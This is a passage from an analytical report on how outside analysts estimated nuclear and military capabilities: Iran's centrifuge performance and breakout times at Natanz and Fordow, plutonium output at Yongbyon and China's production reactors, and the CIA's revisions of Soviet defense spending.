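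The count of centrifuges enriching uranium also applies only to the day it was taken. In November 2010 the IAEA warned that some centrifuges in the working cascades might not be getting gas. Eleven days after that count, Iran stopped all enrichment at Natanz, then resumed within a week, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a Washington research group known as ISIS.

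Counting different centrifuge models as equal causes another error. In May 2025 Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, made up 40 percent of the centrifuges used for production but supplied only about 11 percent of the separative capacity, using the low end of Iran Watch's range for each model. The total of 21,951 centrifuges covers only declared plants. Iran has not let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge manufacturing since early 2021, so it may have others in storage or at secret sites.

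### The rating of the IR-1

For years, the IR-1 was the only centrifuge Iran used to produce enriched uranium in quantity. Its design came from Pakistan's P-1, which came from European machines of the 1960s and 1970s. Iran did not publish the IR-1's specifications, and the IAEA treats a centrifuge's capacity as a trade secret and does not collect it, so outsiders had to estimate the IR-1's capacity.

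Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, collected 33 published estimates in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010). The earliest, from March 2003, was 7 to 15 SWU a year. By the end of 2009 the lowest was 0.44. The estimates fell in bursts as new information appeared, and newcomers to the debate were usually the first to lower them.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Pollack separated "nominal" estimates of what the machine could do on paper from "actual" estimates of what Iran's machines did on average. The nominal figure itself depended on which design analysts thought the IR-1 came from. Those who thought it descended from a European centrifuge with six rotor segments credited each segment with 0.5 SWU, which gave 2 SWU for the IR-1's four segments. Others believed it was a copy of a four-segment machine rated at 3 SWU. Iran Watch notes that Iranian claims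 may also use different units, counting kilograms of uranium hexafluoride instead of kilograms of uranium, which makes a machine look 1.47 times as powerful.

In *Figuring Out Fordow*, Ivan Oelrich, a physicist at the Federation of American Scientists, complained that the usual centrifuge ratings rested on hearsay at best and circular citation at worst. Pollack averaged six estimates of actual performance in Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009) and got a mean of 0.97, with a 95 percent range of 0.11 to 1.83. He cautioned that averaging removes errors only if they are independent. The estimates kept falling as data came in, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had been wrong in the same direction and that averaging could not have corrected them.

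### Working back from the uranium

The dispute peaked in late 2009, after Western governments exposed the unfinished plant at Fordow, where Iran planned to install about 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges. The danger depended on how much enrichment each IR-1 could do, and the only large body of evidence came from Natanz.

Ivanka Barzashka and Oelrich calculated the rating from the material that had gone through the plant. The IAEA had published two sets of figures for the period from 18 November 2008 to 30 October 2009, one from Iran's own records and one from scale readings that the agency had calibrated independently:

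| Uranium hexafluoride, kg | Iran's records | Calibrated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fed into the cascades | 10,395 | 10,412 |
| Low-enriched product | 924 | 814 |
| Tails and dumped gas | – | 9,080 |
| Remainder, mostly held up in cold traps | – | 518 |

A rough version of their calculation, using the calibrated readings, goes like this:

1. Hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the feed contained about 7,040 kilograms of uranium, including 50 kilograms of uranium-235.
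2. The product, at about 3.5 percent, contained 19 kilograms of uranium-235. If the remainder in the traps was about as rich as natural uranium, it held another 2.5.
3. The other 28 or so kilograms must have gone into the tails, which makes the tails 0.46 percent uranium-235.
4. With these amounts, the SWU formula gives about 1,800 SWU for the 346 days, or 1,900 a year.
5. During 2009, the number of machines that Iran was feeding ranged from about 3,900 to 4,900. Dividing by an average of 4,300 gives 0.44 SWU per machine.

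This method divides the whole plant's measured output by the number of centrifuges, so it needs no information about the centrifuge's design. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) argued in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* that recent performance at Natanz was the best available guide to near-term performance at Fordow.

David Albright and Paul Brannan of ISIS disagreed in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment* (2009). They too began with production at Natanz, averaged over nine months of 2009, and arrived at 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine. They called this "undoubtedly too low" because the IAEA's count included machines that were broken or not in use. They judged that new cascades at Fordow could reasonably reach 1.0 to 1.5 SWU per machine. The top of that range was close to Iran's stated goal, but they showed no calculation for it.

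### Where the two estimates parted

Part of the gap arose because Albright and Brannan used Iran's production figures, which were 13 percent higher than the calibrated ones. They also assumed tails of 0.4 percent, which implies more separative work per kilogram of product.

Albright and Brannan tested the figure of 0.44 against Natanz itself in a second critique, *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (2009). At that rating and with tails of 0.4 percent, the 3,936 machines in use in November 2009 would make 704 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride a year. According to Iran's records, the plant was making nearly 1,000. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that their critics had mixed numbers from different calculations, and the arithmetic supports them. Using tails of 0.46 percent raises the prediction to about 770 kilograms, and using the period's average of 4,300 machines as well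 raises it to about 850. Actual production was about 860 kilograms, according to the calibrated readings.

The dispute over idle machines was harder to settle. Albright and Brannan observed that daily production held steady from June to October 2009 while the number of machines enriching fell by a fifth, from about 4,920 to 3,936, as one would expect if the machines that dropped out had been contributing little. Barzashka and Oelrich answered that the production figures again came from Iran's records, and that a small change in the product, from 3.5 to 3.8 percent uranium-235, could explain the whole effect. Using the lowest machine counts instead of averages would raise their rating only to 0.47. They argued that the higher ISIS figure could be right only if at least half of the machines that the IAEA counted as operating were idle.

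Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich suggested two other reasons the centrifuges performed badly. Individual machines were poor, perhaps because Khan's network had supplied defective parts, and the cascades wasted some of the machines' work. Gas of different enrichments mixes between stages, and some gets held up along the way, so 164 connected machines do less than 164 times the work of one. They acknowledged that they could not separate these causes using data for the whole plant.

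Estimating what Natanz was producing doesn't require knowing why its output per machine was low. In *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* (2011), defense analyst Gregory Jones pointed out that 5,200 machines at 0.89 SWU each and 5,750 machines at 0.80 SWU each both give about 4,600 SWU a year. The cause matters a great deal, though, for predicting output at a different plant, such as Fordow. If half of Natanz's machines were broken and the rest were good, a new hall full of working machines could produce twice as much per machine. If all of them were mediocre, or if the cascades themselves were inefficient, Fordow would probably have the same problem.

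### What later records showed

In February 2010 ISIS lowered its estimate of the average at Natanz to between 0.5 and 1.0, and Pollack reported in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) that the two sides now agreed. Inspections over the next two years produced results that both sides had to explain. The ratings below are from Albright and Walrond's *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011), which divides output by the number of machines at the start and at the end of each period. The production rates, for nearly the same periods, are from Jones's *Iran's Rapid Enrichment Progress Moves It Ever Closer to a Nuclear Weapons* (2012).

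| Period | SWU a year per machine | Product, kg of uranium a month |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2009 | 0.49–0.62 | 53 |
| June–July 2009 | 0.51–0.54 | 57 |
| August–October 2009 | 0.55–0.64 | 57 |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 0.88–0.92 | 78 |
| May–August 2010 | 0.90–0.92 | 80 |
| May–August 2011 | 0.74 | 99 |

Barzashka and Oelrich were much closer for 2009. Even ISIS's own recalculation put that year's average at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, though it left out about a tenth of the separative work, which had gone into gas that the operators dumped. But Barzashka and Oelrich were wrong to expect only gradual improvement. The average rose by about half within months of their article, and a follow-up by their organization, described in Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*, found that the machines were performing 60 percent better than the year before. Albright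 and Brannan correctly expected better performance but overestimated the improvement. The average stayed below 1.0, and Iran Watch's later figure, based on IAEA production data, is about 0.8.

Albright and Walrond connect the jump to Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz and led Iran to switch off many more. The damage was mainly in a newer section of the plant. Most of the machines that kept running were in the first section, which may have been working better all along, so removing the others raised the average. When Iran restarted the affected cascades, the average fell again. The jump may therefore have had little to do with Iranian skill. This explanation also lends some support to the ISIS argument that weak machines had lowered the 2009 figures.

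An observer who relied on the number of installed centrifuges would have missed most of the growth in production at Natanz. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009 and 9,330 in May 2012, an increase of 7 percent. Over the same period, its monthly production rose from 57 kilograms of uranium to 158, nearly three times as much. Most of the increase came from Iran putting gas into idle machines, and the rest mainly from better performance per machine.

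### How long Fordow would have needed

The choice of centrifuge rating changed the estimate for Fordow from months to years. The table covers 3,000 machines running all year and uses the benchmark of 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium for one bomb. The figures for natural uranium are based on tails of 0.46 percent, as Barzashka and Oelrich calculated for Natanz. With those tails, a bomb's worth takes 4,450 SWU.

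| SWU a year per machine | Whole plant, SWU a year | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, the figure analysts cited most often | 6,000 | 9 months |
| 1.25, the middle of Albright and Brannan's range | 3,750 | 14 months |
| 0.8, the later average at Natanz | 2,400 | 22 months |
| 0.44, Barzashka and Oelrich | 1,320 | 3.4 years |

Albright and Brannan estimated about a year, partly because they assumed a smaller bomb. They put the weapon-grade uranium needed at 15 to 25 kilograms, depending on the design, plus up to 20 percent for losses in manufacture. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* gives a reason for using the larger benchmark. A bomb that uses less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly require a test. A smaller bomb therefore shortens the enrichment time but may lengthen the total time to a weapon.

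Both sides used these numbers to infer Iran's intentions. US officials had called Fordow the right size for "a bomb or two a year," and Albright and Brannan thought their own estimate agreed with that. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated that the plant would need close to a century to make one year's fuel for a large power reactor, so it made no commercial sense. But at more than three years per bomb, it made little military sense either, and they suspected that it was one of several planned sites. Within days of their first article, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. An error in the estimated capacity of each centrifuge could have changed an analyst's view of the plant's purpose.

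When Fordow started up, it produced much less than any row of the table implies. In November 2012 it was full, with 2,784 centrifuges, but only 696 were enriching. At 0.8 SWU each, those would supply about 560 SWU a year, less than a tenth of the 6,000 that an analyst would have calculated from the planned number of machines and the most-cited rating. Iran was using them to enrich uranium to 20 percent, which is below weapon grade.

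### Starting from enriched uranium

So far the calculation has started from natural uranium, which has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. In reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 3.5 percent, there are only about 28, so most of the unwanted atoms are gone. Reaching that level takes roughly 70 percent of the work of making weapon-grade uranium. If a country already has a stock of reactor-grade uranium, an analyst who counts only its centrifuges will overestimate the time it needs to make weapon-grade uranium.

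The Federation of American Scientists calculated that making the same 27.8 kilograms from 3.5 percent uranium takes 1,328 SWU, if the operators leave 1 percent in the tails. Fordow's 3,000 machines would then need less than three months instead of nine at 2 SWU a year each, or one year instead of 3.4 at 0.44. The feed would be about 1,460 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride. Natanz had produced more than 1,600 kilograms by the end of October 2009, so Iran had enough. Both sides in the dispute expected the IAEA to notice if Iran took it, since the stock was under the agency's surveillance.

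Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium could make up for lost centrifuge capacity. In 2008 Jones estimated that Iran might need two to four years to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but by June 2011 his estimate was two months. Between May and August 2011 the capacity of Natanz fell from 4,600 to 4,300 SWU a year, while Iran's stock of 20 percent enriched uranium rose from 38 to 48 kilograms. Jones's estimate with the new figures was still 62 days.

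ISIS thought two months was far too short and kept its estimate of six. Its analysts doubted that Iran could run cascades built for 3.5 percent uranium on much richer feed without losing efficiency or wasting material. Jones replied that published calculations put the loss from one of the changes at only 3 percent and that ISIS had offered no calculations of its own. ISIS's objection is still reasonable in principle, because the SWU formula gives the work a task requires but doesn't show whether a particular arrangement of pipes can do it. Dividing the required SWU by the plant's capacity therefore gives a time closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

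By 2025 the feed mattered more than the machines. Iran had accumulated 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. Iran Watch then estimated how long a secret plant with 3,132 of Iran's newer centrifuges, about as many machines as Iran had planned for Fordow, would take to make fuel for five weapons:

| Starting material | Work, SWU | Minimum time |
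|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 561 | 15 days |
| 5 percent uranium | 5,987 | 153 days |
| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 496 days |

These times are for smaller bombs than those in the Fordow calculation, and they exclude the months or years needed to build the plant and install the machines. The 33-fold difference between the first row and the last comes entirely from the starting material. After the strikes, outsiders did not know whether Iran had moved the 60 percent uranium beforehand or could dig it out of the rubble. Without knowing that, they could not have worked out whether to expect two weeks or sixteen months, even with an exact count of the surviving centrifuges.

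## Estimating plutonium from the size of a reactor

A country without enriched uranium can build a bomb from plutonium, which it has to make in a reactor. Outsiders estimate how much plutonium it has made from how much heat the reactor produces and how many days it runs. The heat output limits how much plutonium the reactor can make, and analysts can sometimes estimate that output from photographs of the cooling equipment. The number of running days depends on breakdowns, refueling and government orders, so observers have to keep watching the reactor to count them.

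### Why heat sets the limit

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it gives off heat and two or three neutrons. One of these neutrons splits another atom and keeps the chain reaction going. Some of the others enter atoms of uranium-238, which change into plutonium-239 over the following days. Each split yields about the same heat and the same number of spare neutrons, so plutonium builds up in proportion to heat.

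Several weapons programs began with reactors that use graphite to slow the neutrons, because these can run on natural uranium. Such a reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is one megawatt of heat kept up for a day. Producing that heat splits about 1.06 grams of uranium-235, so the reactor makes about five atoms of plutonium for every six atoms of uranium-235 it splits. Analysts usually know this plutonium yield better than any other quantity in the estimate. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (Swegle and Yeaw, 2021) gives 0.8 to 0.9 grams per megawatt-day for most production reactors and 0.95 for one in France.

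The formula for a year's output is:

**grams of plutonium a year = megawatts of heat × 365 × capacity factor × 0.9**

The *capacity factor* is the energy a reactor produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Even a well-run reactor has to stop for maintenance and, in many designs, for refuelling. Fuel used to make weapons plutonium also has to come out early. If it stays in too long, too much of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which can set off a bomb too soon. Designers usually want plutonium-240 to make up no more than about 6 percent of the plutonium.

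This calculation gives the amount of plutonium created inside the fuel. To find how much is available for weapons, an analyst has to subtract what is still in the reactor or in spent fuel, what is lost in reprocessing (dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium), and what is used in nuclear tests.

### A small reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea makes its plutonium at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of Pyongyang. People usually call the graphite reactor there the "5-megawatt reactor" after its electrical rating, but it produces 25 megawatts of heat, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The formula uses heat output, so an analyst who entered 5 instead of 25 would get a fifth of the right answer.

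| Capacity factor | Plutonium, kg a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 30% | 2.5 |

The Korea Times (2021) gave a maximum of 6 kilograms a year, which implies a capacity factor of 73 percent.

The reactor has gone for long periods without producing any plutonium. North Korea shut it down under diplomatic agreements in 1994, for about nine years, and again in 2007, for about six. Dominguez and Smart, in *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* (2021), report that the IAEA saw no sign of operation from early December 2018 until the reactor restarted in 2021. Burkhard and Bridges, in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), report that it stopped again from August to mid-October 2024, probably for refueling.

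If the 2021 restart came at mid-year, the reactor was off for about 32 of the 84 months from 2019 to 2025. If it ran at full power the rest of the time, it would have made 36 kilograms of plutonium. An analyst who knew its exact size but assumed it never stopped would have calculated 57 kilograms, with 16 kilograms of the overestimate coming from 2019 and 2020 alone. Misjudging the reactor's power by a fifth would change the estimate for a full year of operation by only 1.6 kilograms.

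### Signs that a reactor is running

The IAEA has no inspectors at Yongbyon, so it and other observers rely largely on satellite images. When the reactor runs, warm water flows through a channel into the Kuryong River and steam rises from the generator hall. In winter, snow melts around the channel's outlet. Smoke from a coal-fired steam plant and chemical deliveries suggest that the reprocessing plant is working. SIPRI cautions that such evidence provides only limited confidence.

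An observer who knew the flow and temperature of the warm water could also estimate the reactor's power. A flow of one cubic meter a second carries away about 4.2 megawatts for each degree Celsius of warming, so 25 megawatts would warm it by 6 degrees. An ordinary photograph shows neither the flow nor the temperature, so images are better evidence of whether a reactor is on than of how much power it is producing.

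Observers can disagree even about whether a reactor is in service. Yongbyon has a newer light-water reactor with a nominal 100 megawatts of heat. The IAEA judged that it had operated for about 70 percent of the time between August 2024 and August 2025. In November 2025, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), an analysis of satellite images, still described it as in pre-operational testing. Burkhard and Bridges think this reactor could eventually make about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, more than twice the older reactor's limit. They do not know what power it has reached, or whether North Korea can separate plutonium from its fuel, which is a different type from the older reactor's.

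North Korea reprocessed fuel from the older reactor between late January and September 2025. Burkhard and Bridges consider 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium a reasonable estimate of the yield but show no calculation. The reactor could make that much in six to nine months at full power. If the fuel had been in the reactor for about three years, since the 2021 restart, then either the reactor averaged less than a quarter of full power, or North Korea reprocessed only part of the fuel, or the estimate is too low.

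The reactor has been irradiating its next load of fuel since October 2024. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) describes cooling water flowing from January to April 2026. That April the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, reported a "rapid increase in the operations" of the reactor, according to Euronews (2026). In September the agency thought the reactor was probably still using the same load (*IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). By then the fuel could have held nearly 16 kilograms of plutonium, but North Korea cannot use any of it until the fuel is unloaded and reprocessed. However much it runs, the reactor cannot make much more than 8 kilograms a year at its current power.

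### The reactor that analysts saw at Baotou

American analysts made a more basic mistake at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, where they thought they had found a plutonium reactor. In July 1963 the US intelligence community estimated the reactor's power at about 30 megawatts and reported chemical separation and metalworking plants beside it, with elaborate security around it. A reactor of that size would make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year at a capacity factor of 80 percent, which fits the analysts' estimate of one or at most two crude weapons a year.

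Analysts could not tell from the photographs whether the reactor was running. They thought it was air-cooled, in which case it would have released no warm water for a camera to detect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they had concluded by late 1964 that the reactor started in late 1963 or early 1964.

The Baotou site was a fuel factory, which Atomic-Energy.ru identifies as Plant 202. It began production in December 1962 and made uranium fuel rods for the plutonium reactor that China was building at Jiuquan, in the northwestern desert. The plant does not handle separated plutonium. Burr mentions a "small power reactor" at Baotou, but this is hard to believe, because even China's prototype submarine reactor did not start until 1970. Zhang also mentions a reactor there, but says the Americans were wrong to think it produced plutonium. The Americans most likely mistook a building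 at the fuel factory for a reactor.

The analysts correctly reasoned that Baotou was too small to match the Lanzhou uranium plant, and that China must have planned other plutonium reactors. They had photographed many likely areas without finding one. There was little to find at Jiuquan because China had suspended work on the reactor there to finish Lanzhou. The Jiuquan reactor started in October 1966, and China first tested a plutonium device in December 1968, nearly five years after the earliest date the Americans had calculated from Baotou.

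### How powerful were China's reactors?

China made its plutonium in two graphite reactors, the one at Jiuquan and a second at Guangyuan, in Sichuan province, which started in December 1973. The government has never officially stated their power, so analysts tried to work it out from the cooling equipment.

Jiuquan has six cooling towers, each about 30 meters across at the top. In 2011 Zhang calculated that a tower of that size could remove 14 to 140 megawatts of heat. With two towers on standby and 85 percent of the heat passing through the other four, the reactor's power could be 70 to 660 megawatts. Zhang estimated 250 megawatts, partly by comparison with China's unfinished backup plant in caves at Fuling, which he believed was to have three 80-megawatt reactors.

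Later evidence showed that the cave plant was planned with a single 600-megawatt reactor. A Chinese technical article from 1990 had given that power in a passage that seems to cover all three sites. In 2017 Zhang adopted 600 megawatts for both working reactors. The towers were consistent with both the wrong figure and the right one, so they could not have revealed the error.

Even if the design figure is correct, a reactor can run above it as long as the coolant carries off the extra heat before the fuel overheats. Operators can therefore raise the power as they gain experience, or by installing better fuel and pumping more water. The first Soviet production reactor had a design power of 100 megawatts and ran at about 180. Another Soviet reactor, similar to the one at Jiuquan, went from 400 megawatts to 1,200.

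China's reactors also produced more than they were designed to. In 1976 the ministry in charge ordered that the two reactors together produce as much as 2.5 reactors would at the design rate. By 1979 Jiuquan was producing at 20 percent above its original rate and Guangyuan at 30 percent above. Part of the gain at Jiuquan came from running 324 days a year instead of 288, which alone adds 12.5 percent.

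Jiuquan made much less plutonium in its early years than its design power suggests. The reactor broke down often, and in January 1969 swollen fuel blocked a channel and melted. It did not reach its design power until 1975. Under Zhang's 2017 assumptions, it made about 430 kilograms of plutonium from 1967 through 1973, while a 600-megawatt reactor running without pause would have made 1,380 kilograms.

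### How the totals for China changed

In 2011 Zhang estimated that the two reactors had made about 2 tonnes of plutonium in all. Earlier independent estimates had ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes. In 2017 he raised his estimate of the reactors' power from 250 to 600 megawatts, which by itself would have increased his total to 4.8 tonnes. His new total was 3.4 tonnes because he also dated Guangyuan's closure to 1984 instead of 1988 and assumed that both reactors had halved their output from 1980, as China's nuclear industry turned to civilian work.

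Chinese accounts report a decline at Jiuquan in the 1980s but do not say how large it was. Swegle and Yeaw recalculated the total assuming no decline and with Guangyuan running until the end of 1987, and got 5.2 tonnes, which they regard as an upper limit. The extra 1.8 tonnes comes entirely from different assumptions about what two reactors of the same size did after 1979. It would be enough for about 270 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

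The highest estimate came from Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, and Tatiana Anichkina. In 2013 they put Guangyuan's power at 850 megawatts and its output at 280 kilograms a year, citing unnamed Russian scientists who said they had helped the Chinese program. Swegle and Yeaw point out that a reactor of that power would have to run at full power 365 days a year to make that much. Sixteen years at that rate, from 1974 to 1990, would produce the 4.5 tonnes that Esin and Anichkina thought possible by then, so their figure amounts to nominal capacity. Their sources are also doubtful, because Soviet experts had left China nine years before construction began at Guangyuan.

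| Estimate | Power of Jiuquan and Guangyuan, MW | Output in the 1980s | Total made, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2011 | 250 and 250 | At the peak rate until 1984 and 1988 | 2.0 |
| Esin and Anichkina, 2013 | 500 and 850 | At the peak rate, with Guangyuan possibly running until 2009 | 6.3–9.2 |
| Zhang, 2017 | 600 and 600 | Half the peak rate until 1986 and 1984 | 3.4 |
| Swegle and Yeaw, 2021 | 600 and 600 | At the peak rate until 1986 and 1987 | 5.2 |

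Zhang's 2017 figure is the best supported of these, since Chinese sources confirm that the government reduced its demand for plutonium, but it is still uncertain. If output fell by a quarter instead of half, the total would be 560 kilograms higher, and if it fell by three quarters, the total would be 560 kilograms lower.

To estimate China's present stock from the total, Zhang first subtracted 120 to 240 kilograms because making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, had reduced the reactors' plutonium output. Zhang then subtracted 160 kilograms for losses in reprocessing and manufacture, and 200 kilograms for some 38 nuclear tests. That left about 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.6. The 5 percent allowance for losses is low. Soviet plants lost more than 10 percent in reprocessing alone in the 1950s, though they had cut this to between 3 and 5 percent by the mid-1960s.

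These figures assume that China has made no plutonium for weapons since the 1980s. In *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Albright, Burkhard and colleagues are less sure that the Guangyuan reactor is permanently closed. Thermal images show nearly continuous heat at or near the reactor building, which could come from a running reactor or something else. Albright and colleagues estimate that the reactor could make 160 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year at a capacity factor of 80 percent, or 120 to 150 at a more typical 60 percent.

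They consider a new civilian reactor on China's southeast coast a more practical source. It could supply 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, and China is building a second one beside it. Satellites photographed water flowing from the first reactor's cooling system in August and September 2024 and again in April 2025, but the operators may only have been testing the system.

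## Estimating weapons from what a military spends

Money, unlike a reactor's heat, does not correspond to a fixed amount of output. How many tanks a billion rubles buys depends on prices, wages and how well the factories work, and outsiders rarely know all three. Outsiders still estimate spending, for militaries and now for AI developers, because it puts missiles, aircraft and soldiers on a single scale, which floor space cannot. Spending also indicates how much a state is giving up for its weapons.

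The CIA estimated Soviet defense spending for four decades because changes in the defense budget Moscow published did not reliably follow changes in actual spending.

### From weapons to rubles

Analysts called their technique the building-block method. For weapons, it went roughly like this:

1. Count the weapons of each type that the Soviet forces acquire in a year.
2. Estimate what each would cost in dollars if an American factory made it.
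3. Convert the dollars into rubles, using a separate ratio for each type of product.
4. Add up the results, along with pay, maintenance, construction and research.

The dollar total was an estimate of what the United States would have to spend to duplicate the Soviet effort. The ruble total, divided by gross national product (GNP), gave the burden of defense on the Soviet economy.

The conversion ratios were the weak point. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a Business Week article, analysts had few prices for Soviet weapons and based most ratios on similar civilian goods. Their last full set of civilian prices dated from a 1955 Soviet price reform, and they had updated it for 20 years with estimated trends.

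The dollar-to-ruble ratios also varied widely. In the CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), written for the agency's director, Moscow's missile defenses cost 100 million rubles that year, or $165 million, and interceptor aircraft cost 300 million rubles, or $720 million. A ruble was therefore worth $1.65 for missile defenses and $2.40 for interceptors. For all military and space spending, the CIA equated 20.4 billion rubles with about $56 billion, or roughly $2.75 to the ruble.

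This method calculates the cost from a count of weapons, so the cost can't reveal any weapons that the analysts did not count. Dividing the ruble figure by the prices that the analysts used only gives back their original count, and dividing it by any other prices gives a wrong number.

Cost can still help rule out an implausible forecast. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, James Noren describes how the agency's economists checked projections of Soviet fighter and missile production for air defense. They found the projections unrealistically high because building that much would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry than anyone expected.

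### One budget, two arsenals

Suppose an outsider knows that an army spends 600 million rubles a year on tanks. If a tank costs 200,000 rubles, the army gets 3,000 a year. But if the factories waste half their labor and materials, each tank costs 400,000 rubles and the army gets 1,500.

| Spending, million rubles | Cost of a tank, rubles | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200,000 | 3,000 |
| 600 | 400,000 | 1,500 |
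| 1,200 | 400,000 | 3,000 |

Now suppose the outsider has counted 3,000 new tanks and estimated spending by assuming that each cost 200,000 rubles. When better evidence shows that a tank costs 400,000, the outsider moves from the first row to the last. Estimated spending doubles to 1,200 million rubles, but the number of tanks stays the same. Someone who hears only the new spending figure and still assumes the old price will conclude that the army bought 6,000 tanks.

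### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA announced a correction of this kind. Noren, who later wrote a history of the agency's defense estimates with Noel Firth, gives the old and new figures in constant 1970 prices:

| | Estimate of 1975 | Estimate of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
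| Share of GNP | 6–8% | 11–13% |

About 90 percent of the increase, or about 21 billion rubles for 1975, came from what the CIA had learned about ruble prices and costs. The rest, a little over 2 billion rubles, came from programs that analysts had missed or underestimated. The agency said that the revision did not change its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces. The revision also had little effect on the estimated dollar cost, which did not depend on Soviet efficiency. Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet military industry was "about half as efficient as we thought."

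According to Business Week, the error was found when one analyst from the CIA and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, went into the field and obtained classified Soviet figures. These showed that the CIA's total for 1970 was only about half of what it should have been. "I doubt we could ever have caught this by economic analysis," one analyst told the magazine. A better count of tanks would not have helped, because the main error was not in the count.

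Business Week doubted that prices explained the whole revision. Its comparison for 1975 starts from a lower total than Noren's and breaks the revision down by category. The figures for weapons and construction come from subtracting the other categories from the total.

| Billion rubles, 1975 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
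| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

If factories are half as efficient as an analyst assumed, the same weapons cost twice as much. The estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled, so inefficiency alone could explain the increase only if arms factories were about a quarter as efficient as the CIA had assumed. Soviet civilian industry would then be about twice as efficient as military industry, which nobody believed. The magazine suspected that the agency had also underestimated the number or quality of the weapons. For example, Soviet equipment that Israel captured in the 1973 war had been unexpectedly sophisticated.

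Noren and Business Week may both be right, because they seem to start from different estimates. The magazine reports that a joint CIA–DIA task force had already doubled the share of weapons and construction by early 1975, apparently by crediting the Soviets with more or better weapons. The task force also trimmed other categories, so the total barely moved. Noren's 90 percent comes from comparing the 1976 estimate with the one from a year earlier, and would leave out the task force's change. If so, analysts did raise their opinion of the arsenal somewhat, but that isn't why the estimate of total spending doubled.

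### How a price correction turned into an arms buildup

Many Americans took the new figures as evidence of a bigger Soviet military. Arthur Macy Cox wrote in The New York Review of Books in November 1980 that newspapers and television had reported the CIA's doubling of its estimate of Soviet defense spending. He thought most members of Congress now believed the spending itself had doubled during the 1970s. Cox also cited Richard Nixon, who wrote that during the first arms control talks the CIA had given presidents figures half as high as they should have been. Nixon said that partly because of this blunder, Americans would be "looking down the nuclear barrel in the mid-1980s."

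The revision also influenced Team B, a panel of outside experts whom CIA Director George Bush had appointed to challenge the agency's view of Soviet power. One member, General Daniel Graham, said two things had prompted a darker view of Soviet intentions, the new estimate of the military's share of GNP and the discovery of a large civil defense program.

The CIA had warned against this reading in its own report of October 1976. It explained that it had raised its estimate of the defense burden although the burden itself had not grown, and that Soviet arms industries were "far less efficient than formerly believed." The agency estimated that Soviet defense activities, measured in constant dollars, grew by 3 percent a year from 1970 to 1979, or about 30 percent in total, which is substantial but far less than a doubling.

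Cox thought the news should have been "cause for jubilation," since an inefficient rival does get fewer weapons for each extra ruble. But Graham's inference about intentions had some basis, because a government that spends 12 percent of its national product on an arsenal wants it more than one that spends 7 percent on the same arsenal. The revision was therefore some evidence about Soviet priorities, though it added little to what anyone knew about Soviet missiles.

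Dollar figures also caused confusion. In 1980 Ronald Reagan told veterans that the Soviets were outspending the United States by 50 percent. That was the CIA's comparison for 1979 in dollars, and in rubles the gap was 30 percent. For the dollar figure, the agency priced each Soviet soldier at the pay of an American doing a similar job. The Soviet Union had 4.4 million people in its forces, mostly conscripts on about a fifth of American pay, while the United States had 2.1 million volunteers. With this method, a pay raise for American troops would increase estimated Soviet spending even if nothing changed in the Soviet Union.

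In 1977, Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless called the dollar estimates the best single measure of the two countries' efforts. They are a reasonable estimate of what it would cost the United States to match Soviet forces, but they don't measure what Moscow paid.

### The procurement plateau

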